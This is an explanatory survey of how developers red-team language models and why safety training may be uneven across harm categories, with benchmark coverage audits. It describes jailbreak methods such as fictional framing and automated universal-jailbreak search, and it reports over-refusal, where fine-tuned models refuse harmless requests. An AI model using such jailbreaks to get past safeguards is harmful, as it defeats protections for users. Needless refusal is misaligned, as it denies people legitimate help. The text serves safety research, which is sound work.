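# Uneven Safety Training Across Kinds of Harm, and the Role of Red-Teaming Attention

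## How models are red-teamed and trained to refuse

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, when it learns to predict a large body of existing text. That text includes scams and threats as well as recipes, and a model that has only been pretrained can help with all of them. Developers therefore add safety training after pretraining to teach the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

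Developers look for places where that teaching has failed by deliberately trying to make their own models behave harmfully. This is called red-teaming, after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. This loop can directly repair only the weaknesses that probing finds. If red-teamers concentrate on some kinds of harm, the finished model could be well defended against those and weak against others.

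### The loop, step by step

Suppose a developer is preparing a general-purpose assistant that should refuse, among other things, to write fifty five-star reviews of a restaurant for an owner who wants to post them under invented names.

Developers first choose which harms to probe. A harm category is one class of harmful request or behaviour, such as consumer fraud. A taxonomy is an organised list of these categories, often with several levels of detail, such as fraud, then consumer fraud, then fake reviews. Developers also decide how to divide the effort. Red-teaming attention is the share of attackers' time, prompts or money that goes to a given kind of harm. For example, out of a hundred hours, sixty might go to consumer fraud, thirty to harassment, ten to privacy and none to cheating at school. A developer can make this choice without noticing, through the wording of the instructions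 to the attackers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and concluded that the coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because instructions limit the harms an exercise can bring up.

Someone then has to write the attacks. The simplest approach is to ask for the reviews directly. If the assistant declines, the attacker may ask instead for a chapter of a novel in which a dishonest restaurant owner posts all fifty reviews, quoted in full. A prompt that gets around a model's refusals in this way is called a jailbreak. Automated red-teaming, in which a program or model writes the attacks, can be done on a very large scale. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public safety report on that family of models, the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for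 universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

The resulting prompts form an attack dataset, a collection written to elicit harmful behaviour, which developers use for testing, training or both. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse such datasets. The researchers argue that the choice of which harms to include shapes both the tests and the safeguards that follow.

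Next, people or a judge model, which is a model that stands in for a human labeler, label the assistant's answers as harmful or safe. The judge model in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) labels whether the request in each exchange is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. One label doesn't determine the others, since an answer can be safe without being a refusal, and a refusal can be a mistake.

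The failure rate, calculated from the labels, is the share of harmful requests in a category that the model fulfils. If the assistant writes the reviews for 12 of 100 plain requests, its failure rate is 12%. The attack success rate is the failure rate on requests that attackers have rewritten or refined to get past refusals. It might be 40% with the novel and similar disguises. A failure rate on plain requests can't be usefully compared with an attack success rate.

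After that, the developer trains the model on the failures and tests it again with the old attacks and preferably new ones too. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces, mitigates and retests each reported jailbreak. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search at first succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks against the complete system, and on none after further mitigations. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those too, and the institute expects more of the same kind.

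Retesting can also mislead because a model may have learned little beyond the particular attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, as a precaution, half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. This checks whether the defence holds against unfamiliar wording, but not against unfamiliar harms, because the set spans only biology, violence and cybersecurity. Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that a dataset or exercise tests, and how evenly it tests them. This set's coverage is narrow, though OpenAI tests other harms with other prompts.

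### What training on the failures involves

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct method. The developer pairs each request with the answer the model should have given, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more likely. For a request to write fake restaurant reviews, the answer could be a short refusal with an offer to draft a card inviting real diners to comment.

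OpenAI generates many such targets automatically, through a process described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category with a written policy. The developers put the policy in front of the prompt, record a reasoning model's reasoning and answer, and use a judge model to discard unsafe answers. Then they remove the policy text and train on the prompt with the recorded reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. The targets include outright refusals, full answers to harmless requests, and "safe-completions", which give general information but leave out operational detail.

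Preference training starts with a person or a judge model picking the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores new answers, then train the assistant to give answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

Reinforcement learning, more generally, lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Everything then depends on the score. Yuan and colleagues multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, helpfulness *h* and safety *s*:

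*r* = *h* × *s*

If the reward is helpfulness (*h*) multiplied by safety (*s*), fifty convincing fake reviews might score *h* = 1 but *s* = 0, for a reward of zero. A curt refusal is completely safe but barely helpful, so it might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A refusal that also offers an honest invitation card might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training would push the assistant towards that response.

*CHASE* (2026), which alternates between training an attacker and a defender, uses a blunter reward rule. The defender earns 0 for complying with a harmful prompt and at least 0.55 for any refusal, with a bonus for better refusals. This stage of training contains no harmless prompts, so the reward does not discourage refusing them. *CHASE* relies on frozen parameters to preserve helpfulness.

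Safety training can overshoot and cause over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, an assistant might refuse to write an invitation card because it contains the word "reviews". *RISA* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a small amount of safety data made models safer, but too much made them refuse safe prompts. In an extreme case from *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a fine-tuned model gave the same refusal, word for word, to all 200 harmless instructions in a test. A benchmark containing only harmful requests could not distinguish such a model from one that refuses selectively. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* guards against over-refusal by making half of its 26,000 reinforcement-learning prompts harmless.

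Training on one category of harm can also improve a model's behaviour in another, which is called transfer. For example, training an assistant to refuse requests for fake reviews might make it less willing to write a pupil's essay for them. The amount of transfer may depend on the training method as well as the data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a form of preference training, and found that the method changes how refusal works inside the model.

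### Filters around the model

Most large developers also use filters, which are separate programs, usually classifiers, that screen the trained model's inputs or outputs. The assistant might write all fifty reviews, but a filter could block them before the user sees them.

For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model examines the response and can block it. OpenAI trains the model's own biology refusals separately from these classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. The separation is clearer at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards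 lifted.

Filters matter here mainly because they can hide or create differences between harms. If a model refused equally well in every category but the product had filters only for biology and cybersecurity, the product's protection would still be uneven. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content without the filters, which makes the results better evidence about safety training, though weaker evidence of what a user would encounter.

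### Uneven is different from unsafe

A category profile is a model's failure rates listed category by category. Here are three imaginary assistants, tested on equal numbers of harmful requests in each category:

| Assistant | Consumer fraud | Harassment | Privacy | Cheating at school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

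C has the highest average failure rate, but its rates are similar across categories, so there is no neglected category to explain. A and B have the same average, but only B shows the pattern expected if attackers had spent their hundred hours on the first three columns.

Averages can hide uneven changes across categories. On OpenAI's hard test conversations, the unweighted average rate of safe responses across eight categories rose from 91.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 93.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. The rate rose from 80.8% to 98.2% for hate but fell from 80.0% to 70.8% for gore (gratuitously graphic content). OpenAI built these tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use, and some of the gap between categories may come from differences in how hard the selected conversations were.

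### The hypothesis as four links

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) comes close to stating the hypothesis. It compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version trained for safety with reinforcement learning. Robustness improved a lot for harassment and misinformation, but little or not at all in some other categories. In the safety-trained version, a measure of the compute needed for a successful attack differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime. The paper's explanation is that safety training data probably contain far more examples of some harms than others. The evidence for that skew comes from other researchers' work on safety datasets, so the explanation is an inference about this particular model. The paper does not explain how the data became skewed.

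The full hypothesis is a chain:

1. Red-teaming attention is uneven across harm categories.
2. The training data inherit the unevenness.
3. Safety training fixes mostly what the data contain.
4. The released model is therefore weak where nobody looked.

If attention is uneven, some categories of harm should receive many times more red-teaming hours, prompts or money than others, and a few should receive almost none. The claim fails if effort is already spread widely, or if automated attacks have become so cheap to run that even the least popular category gets plenty of testing.

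If the training data follow this pattern, they should include many examples of consumer fraud and almost none of cheating at school. But developers can prevent this imbalance by writing extra examples for categories that have few, or by drawing on real conversations. OpenAI did something like this within biology. For GPT-5.6, it combined synthetic and production examples and added more of the kinds of request that earlier models had handled poorly.

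The claim about what training fixes is, I think it fair to say, the crux.

If uneven red-teaming attention explains uneven safety, leaving one category out of training should leave its failure rate nearly unchanged while the rates for the trained categories fall. Strong transfer between categories would disprove this explanation, because training on fraud and harassment would then also reduce failures on cheating. Early evidence is mixed. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that models represent harm in general and also carry separate signals for particular categories, and that either can trigger a refusal. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) found models that robustly defended Mexican people against xenophobic attacks but left Chinese people much more exposed, which looks more like memorised cases than a general rule.

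If the last link holds, failure rates in the released model will be highest where attention was lowest, and moving attention to a neglected category will bring its rate down. The link fails if neglected categories turn out safe anyway, perhaps because the model rarely gave harmful answers there to begin with. Copyright may be an example of the predicted weakness. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) dropped copyright items from its safety test because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. The paper suggests that the red-teaming data probably had no decent copyright examples, though the written principles behind the training might also be at fault.

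An uneven profile can arise without this chain. A developer may deliberately permit more in some categories, some harms may be harder to recognise and refuse, or errors in the tests and labels may create apparent differences that are not in the model's behaviour.

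## What decides which harms red-teamers probe

### Attackers who chose their own topics

In one of the first large red-teaming exercises, which Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, Anthropic mostly let the attackers choose which harms to probe. It recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. It asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Beyond a brief list of example topics, they had to rely on their own creativity, and Anthropic did not tell them what counted as harmful.

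Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn, the worker saw two possible answers from the model and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used the choices from about 17,700 of these conversations for preference training, so the workers' preferences about topics shaped the safety training fairly directly.

To see which topics the workers favoured, the researchers had reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 of the 38,961 attacks, with up to two topics each from a list of 20. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse came up less often. Reviewers also often used the label "other", so the list missed some of what the workers had tried.

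Some of this probably comes from the design. Instructions to seek obnoxious and offensive statements direct workers towards insults rather than, say, tax fraud. The researchers also encouraged workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for disturbing material, which was a sensible protection but may well have steered them away from child abuse and self-harm. Pay mattered too, because Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewards speed. Some reused a template asking for an insulting term for one group after another. About 50 workers produced around 80% of the attacks, so the data heavily reflects the habits of a few people.

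Nobody in the exercise attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data had included Python programs. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they didn't want to narrow the workers' thinking. They contrast their exercise with the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which used experts chosen for their specialities. That team's categories included copyright and trademarks, which the Anthropic exercise neither uncovered nor considered. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* found safety-trained models weak on copyright, but the models and years differ, so the overlap is little more than a coincidence.

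The exercise is four years old and used models far weaker than today's, but it is still unusually informative because Anthropic published the instructions, the pay and the attacks together.

### What the instructions ask for

Specific instructions determine in advance which harms red-teamers probe, rather than leaving the choice to habit. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, and found 13 dimensions on which instructions vary. The most relevant to attention are how specifically the instructions name a risk, whether they define harm, whether they give examples, and what expertise they require of the attackers. Others include length, time limits, incentives and rules about forbidden actions.

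Instructions to red-teamers range from asking for any bad behaviour to naming a single field and dividing it into subcategories. Some never define harm, while others give criteria for each category. Two exercises testing the same system for the same class of harm could therefore ask for almost entirely different things. The review covers only published work, and some reports of red-teaming don't describe their instructions.

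Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They started with five real texts written for human red-teamers by or for Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each text in nine versions, for a total of 45 sets of instructions. Each version named one of three domains of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies or their minds) at one of three levels of detail. For bodily harm, the broad version named physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version added an emphasis on instructions for making the poison ricin.

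The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts for each set and refined them with PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly revises an attack against the target model. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks in total on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had 20,812 valid results after discarding failed responses. A judge model scored each answer out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

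The attack success rates were as follows:

| Domain named in the instructions | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions made attacks on autonomy and physical safety less successful. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded least often at the middle level of detail and most often at the narrowest. These are averages, and results differed widely between target models. On GLM-5.2, the largest model in the test, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under broad instructions but only about 5% of the time when the instructions named loss of life or ricin. Feffer and colleagues think that naming such a severe harm triggered strong refusals, which vaguer attacks avoided. On a small Mistral model,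 narrowing the autonomy target cut success from 23.8% to 9.7%, which they attribute to the attacker having less room to search.

A red team that wants many successful attacks has a reason to keep its instructions broad or to move away from well-guarded harms. But finding out whether a particular harm is well guarded requires specifically asking red-teamers to probe it, even though few attacks may succeed.

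Attack success also varied with other properties of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. It was higher for short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) than for medium ones (14.9%). These comparisons are observational, because the researchers took these properties as they found them in the rewritten texts. With only five source texts, the apparent effect of examples may come from something else about the texts that had them.

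Feffer and colleagues fitted a regression to compare the influence of the instructions with that of the target model. Changing the domain named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of eliciting harm (successes divided by failures) by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed, multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, though neither effect was very large. The comparison is rough because the two factors describe the typical spread across only three domains and five models. The full regression accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

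The experiment relied on one main attacker and one judge model. The main patterns held up when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as a target. But a model following instructions written for people may not respond to them as people would, and the researchers say their simulations can't replace a study with human red-teamers.

The review is better evidence of what red-teamers pay attention to than the odds from the experiment. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded once the instructions had named a harm, not which harms attackers would have chosen themselves. Attackers can be expected to look for psychological harm when told to. It does follow, as Feffer and colleagues argue, that an exercise can't rule out harms no one was asked to look for.

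### Datasets that pass on their categories

Many red-teamers start from somebody else's prompts instead of writing their own. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, ten of whom reused existing datasets. Some had few to choose from when they began, and others picked a dataset that earlier papers had used so that they could compare results fairly. That is good scientific practice, but it can also keep a list of harms in use for years just because earlier work used it.

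A borrowed dataset comes with its creators' idea of harm. Two interviewees took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used collection of 500 adversarial strings. Another used BeaverTails, which sorts its questions into 14 categories, so someone who works with it is unlikely to probe harms outside them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners rarely questioned the definitions they inherited. One considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy, which assumes that the taxonomy is complete.

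Automatic filters can have the same effect. One interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in real conversations, then kept those whose answers a second classifier, Llama Guard, had marked as unsafe. Harms that the tools were not built to recognise would tend to drop out, and the person running the filter might never notice.

Practitioners sometimes change the prompt collections they inherit. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another standard collection, because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. Even if he was right about the labels, his tests covered copyright less thoroughly unless he wrote replacements. Building a dataset from scratch involves similar judgments. To test for prejudice against stigmatised groups, one team collected candidate stigmas from papers and from people they asked, then kept only those that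 seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

Red-teamers can instead derive the categories from the attacks. One interviewee collected real attempts by users to manipulate a chatbot, then sorted them into six types of risk. Another fixed 22 categories before starting. Fixed categories guarantee that someone looks at each one. Sorting afterwards can reveal a harm that nobody had listed, but the labels are more subjective.

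Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of red-teaming as a search problem, in which good coverage meant exploring as much of the space of prompts as possible. This is a different goal from covering the kinds of harm, and a search can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might find a thousand new ways to ask for the same poison but miss other kinds of harm.

The interviews are better evidence about academic research than about companies. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Academic datasets reach developers, but these interviews can't show how often, or how much data developers add of their own.

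### Recruiting the public

If red-teamers probe a narrow range of harms because their teams are drawn from a narrow group of people, inviting the public should widen that range. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three attempts to do this in late 2024, all involving the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The organisers wanted to address two criticisms of red-teaming inside companies: that it favours developers' lists of harms over those users might draw up, and that common lists are too general to fit local circumstances.

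Any adult living in the United States could enrol in the first exercise, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and 457 people did. NIST had already chosen the scenarios, in which participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Despite the open recruitment, this list of harms was narrower than the one Anthropic's crowdworkers had found for themselves two years earlier.

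The second exercise took place in person at a security conference, with a team drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the first. They attacked office software across six risk categories from an established list. They also assessed whether the list was useful for red-teaming, which few exercises ask attackers to do.

The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Here the choice of people plausibly did change which harms were found, because recognising a local stereotype takes local knowledge. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced useful data for building new tests. They don't give failure rates by harm for any of the three exercises, so it's unclear whether a more varied team finds more kinds of harm when the organisers still choose the targets.

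### Tests that the law forbids

For some harms, a successful attack is itself a crime. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that prompting a model directly for such images is illegal in the United States. Developers therefore either test with legal stand-ins for the forbidden content or avoid the tests. No standard test dataset exists, since possessing one would also be illegal.

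Developers also can't simply hand this testing to someone else. Reporting hotlines can legally hold the material and help others build detectors, but they can't test whether a generative model will produce it. In the United States, only law enforcement is allowed to do that, and Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or technical skill. Testing can also traumatise the testers, which is a reason to limit human testing even where it is legal.

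Proxy tests can miss harmful content that a model produces by combining concepts it learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate photographs of people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses. The models could then draw blonde people in glasses, although no training photograph showed one. Similarly, a model that has learned to depict children and, separately, adult nudity might combine the two. Testers can lawfully check whether a model has learned some of these concepts, but not whether its safeguards prevent the combination, so they have no failures to train on.

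US law is also hard to apply in advance. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that a wholly synthetic image may be lawful unless it is obscene or depicts an identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious value, so no automated attack could reliably stay within the law.

Legal uncertainty discourages some people from red-teaming. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, says Thorn would red-team more if it knew which parts were legally risky. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to protect companies that test their models for this material. One objection is that offenders could pose as safety staff, so she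 suggests limiting the protection to a company's own employees and contractors.

Britain has gone further by creating a legal defence for testers whom the government authorises. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that the law blocked companies from testing for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson 2025). The government proposed the defence, and Parliament included it in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Mai and colleagues report that the defence was not yet operational as of November 2026.

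The United States has no federal equivalent. Mai and colleagues list no testing exemption in any state, but Mithani reports that Arkansas's possession law makes an exception for adversarial testing. A state exception wouldn't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

The legal limits also vary by harm and by country. In England and Wales, it is a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. The 2025 US federal law covers only distributing such images, although some states go further. A red team may therefore be able to run a test in San Francisco that would be legally risky in London.

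Most of these laws concern images, so they restrict tests of image generators more than tests of text generators. Hanson says the British defence also extends to other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, which a language model could write.

Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to child-safety principles that include red-teaming, and Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation. Developers can also clean their training data and filter their models' outputs. Concern about child abuse material is therefore high, but direct testing is restricted. Anyone who only counted test prompts would mistake the restriction for indifference.

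### Too few people who can judge the answers

Few people can tell whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, though anyone can ask for them. Ganguli and colleagues faced this problem when crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, because nobody knew whether the workers could evaluate the replies. One of the practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues made the same point about poison gas, and another warned that jailbreaks often look more dangerous than they are. Without an expert, a red team may record a confidently worded but nonsensical answer as a serious failure, or miss a correct answer that looks dull.

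The experts who take part in red-teaming help determine which harms are tested properly. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Kennedy and colleagues add that the people able to carry out expert red-teaming at scale mostly work for AI companies. If so, these companies' hiring decisions largely determine which specialist harms receive skilled attention. A company that hires virologists but no consumer fraud specialists will learn much more about its models' failures in virology than in consumer fraud.

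Outside experts could fill some of the gaps, but they need access to the models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees said that OpenAI had cut off their lab's access after the lab's red-teaming triggered a warning for breaking the usage rules. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply, and did not attack those models. This is one reason so much public evidence about red-teaming comes from open-weight models.

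The size of the shortage is uncertain. These works mention it in passing, and none counts the available experts or compares one field with another.

### Severity and safety frameworks

Developers direct red-teaming more deliberately through their safety frameworks, policies in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the protections it will require if it finds them. These frameworks focus effort on biological, chemical and cyber risks, the same fields that OpenAI's filters cover.

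Developers prioritize harms for red-teaming by severity. A single failure that helped someone release a pathogen could kill a great many people, and updating the model afterward would not undo that. A fake restaurant review does much less damage, and the website can remove it.

A draft law that Anthropic has proposed to members of the US Congress turns this reasoning into numerical thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic says the bill represents the proposals in its policy framework for advanced AI.

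The bill sets a threshold for government action, so it is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic divides its red-teaming hours. But it would give outside evaluators a reason to concentrate on the same short list, because they would have to report any imminent risk on it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The list omits harassment, self-harm and ordinary fraud, regardless of how many people they affect.

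Whether severity justifies the imbalance depends partly on how often the model gives each kind of harmful answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harmful answer about pathogens has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or 0.01 expected deaths. Suppose also that one harmful answer about self-harm has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a single death, or 0.0001 expected deaths. The pathogen answer is a hundred times worse. But if the model gives a thousand times as many harmful answers about self-harm, those answers cause ten times as many expected deaths in total. Someone who accepts the severity argument can therefore still disagree with a developer's priorities if they estimate the probabilities or the number of harmful answers differently.

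Some counts exist for frequent harms. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation, which the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received in the first half of 2025. This is a count of reports, not victims, and many of the reports may concern tools other than the leading assistants. Still, they describe harm that is already happening, whereas the case for focusing on biology rests mostly on harm that developers hope to prevent.

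People with much smaller budgets also rank harms by severity. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that most of the prompts in his dataset concerned illegal activity, which he considered the most important and most straightforward kind of harm. He included a few prompts about fake celebrity news, which he considered less severe.

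## How attack prompts and benchmark questions are spread across harms

Choices like that researcher's are visible in the prompts, so anyone with a copy of the dataset can check them. A coverage audit does this by counting how many prompts concern each kind of harm. Since 2024, several teams have audited attack datasets and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models.

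These audits are mainly evidence about whether red-teaming attention is uneven. They are weaker evidence about training data, because developers don't necessarily train on the prompts researchers publish.

### How a coverage audit works

The auditor chooses a taxonomy, assigns every prompt to one or more of its categories, and compares the number of prompts in each category. When there are thousands of prompts, a language model usually assigns the categories.

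Suppose an attack dataset contains 100 prompts: 60 about consumer fraud, 20 about harassment, 15 about privacy and 5 about cheating at school. The simplest measure of spread is the share of categories with at least one prompt, which here is four out of four, or 100%. But it would also be 100% if 97 prompts were about fraud and the other three categories had one prompt each.

The effective number of categories also reflects how evenly the prompts are spread. It starts from the entropy of the shares. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of prompts in each category, and ln is the natural logarithm, the entropy is

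*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

The effective number is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *H*. For shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the four terms are 0.306, 0.322, 0.285 and 0.150, which add up to 1.063. Raising *e* to that power gives about 2.9, so the dataset is about as varied as one that divides its prompts equally among 2.9 categories. With 25 prompts in each category, the effective number would be exactly 4, and with 97 prompts about fraud, it would be about 1.2.

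Neither measure shows which category is short of prompts, so an audit also needs to list the counts. Most of the audits below give counts or the share of categories touched. The effective number is easy to calculate for those that publish enough detail.

### Public attack datasets in 2024

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) pooled 3,656 prompts from ten public datasets to see which harms they covered. They first merged the datasets' lists of harms and split vague categories such as "illegal activities". They then had GPT-4 sort the prompts and told it to choose "others" when unsure. Four of the researchers read the prompts that fitted nowhere and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes. The final list had 44 categories, from personal insults to advice on operating dangerous machinery.

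If the datasets' prompts had been spread evenly, each category would have had about 83. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes had more than that, while self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of personal data had fewer. There were about three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm.

A three-to-one gap in the number of prompts makes testing for self-harm less precise, but failures can still be measured. If a model fails equally often in both categories, the margin of error on its self-harm failure rate will be about 1.7 times as wide as in the other category, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

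The shortage was worse in some other categories. Xie and colleagues wanted just ten prompts per category for a balanced benchmark, but after they removed duplicates and poor prompts from the pool, many categories had too few left, so they wrote new ones. Only 26 of the 440 prompts in the finished benchmark are identical to an earlier prompt, though partly because the team also reworded prompts it kept.

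Zeng, Yang and colleagues, in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, took their categories from written rules instead of from existing datasets. They went through eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, and extracted every risk they found. This gave them 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 broader categories. They then checked which of the 45 appeared in three leading benchmarks. The prompt counts in this table come from Xie and colleagues' survey of earlier datasets:

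| Benchmark | Prompts | Categories touched, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | 12 | 27% |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 23 | 51% |
| SALAD-Bench | about 21,000 | 32 | 71% |

A benchmark's size is a poor guide to how many categories of harm it covers. HEx-PHI is the smallest of the three but covers nearly twice as many categories as HarmBench. SALAD-Bench has about 40 times as many prompts as HarmBench but covers fewer than three times as many categories.

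The three benchmarks also concentrate on different harms. HEx-PHI has many prompts about fraud, adult content and privacy, while SALAD-Bench has more about toxic content and defamation. Only HarmBench concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Twenty-one of the 45 categories appear in at most one of the benchmarks.

Zeng and colleagues name five categories that all three benchmarks miss: automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, deterring people from taking part in democracy, unfair market practices, and discrimination against protected groups. They worry most about automated decision-making, because regulators in all three jurisdictions recognise the risk of letting AI decide who gets a loan or a home.

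The two audits are not fully independent, because the two teams largely sorted the same prompts into different lists of harms. The datasets that Xie and colleagues pooled include HarmBench and HEx-PHI, as well as AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, which SALAD-Bench incorporates.

The attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022 also include more about hate speech than about self-harm. SALAD-Bench incorporates these attacks too, so the topics the crowdworkers chose still affect which prompts researchers use.

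Ganguli and colleagues also grouped attacks without starting from a fixed list of harms. They plotted the attacks on a map that placed similar ones close together, then read them and named the clusters they saw. A map like this can reveal a topic that is missing from every taxonomy, but it is less useful for comparing datasets because a person has to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins.

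Attention was uneven across harms in public datasets up to 2024. The gap between fraud and self-harm is smaller than the hypothesis predicts, but the categories with almost no prompts fit the hypothesis better.

### Unlisted harms and AI agents

The audits from 2025 and 2026 cover gaps other than the shortage of self-harm prompts. None repeats Xie and colleagues' count on newer datasets, so they can't show whether that shortage persists.

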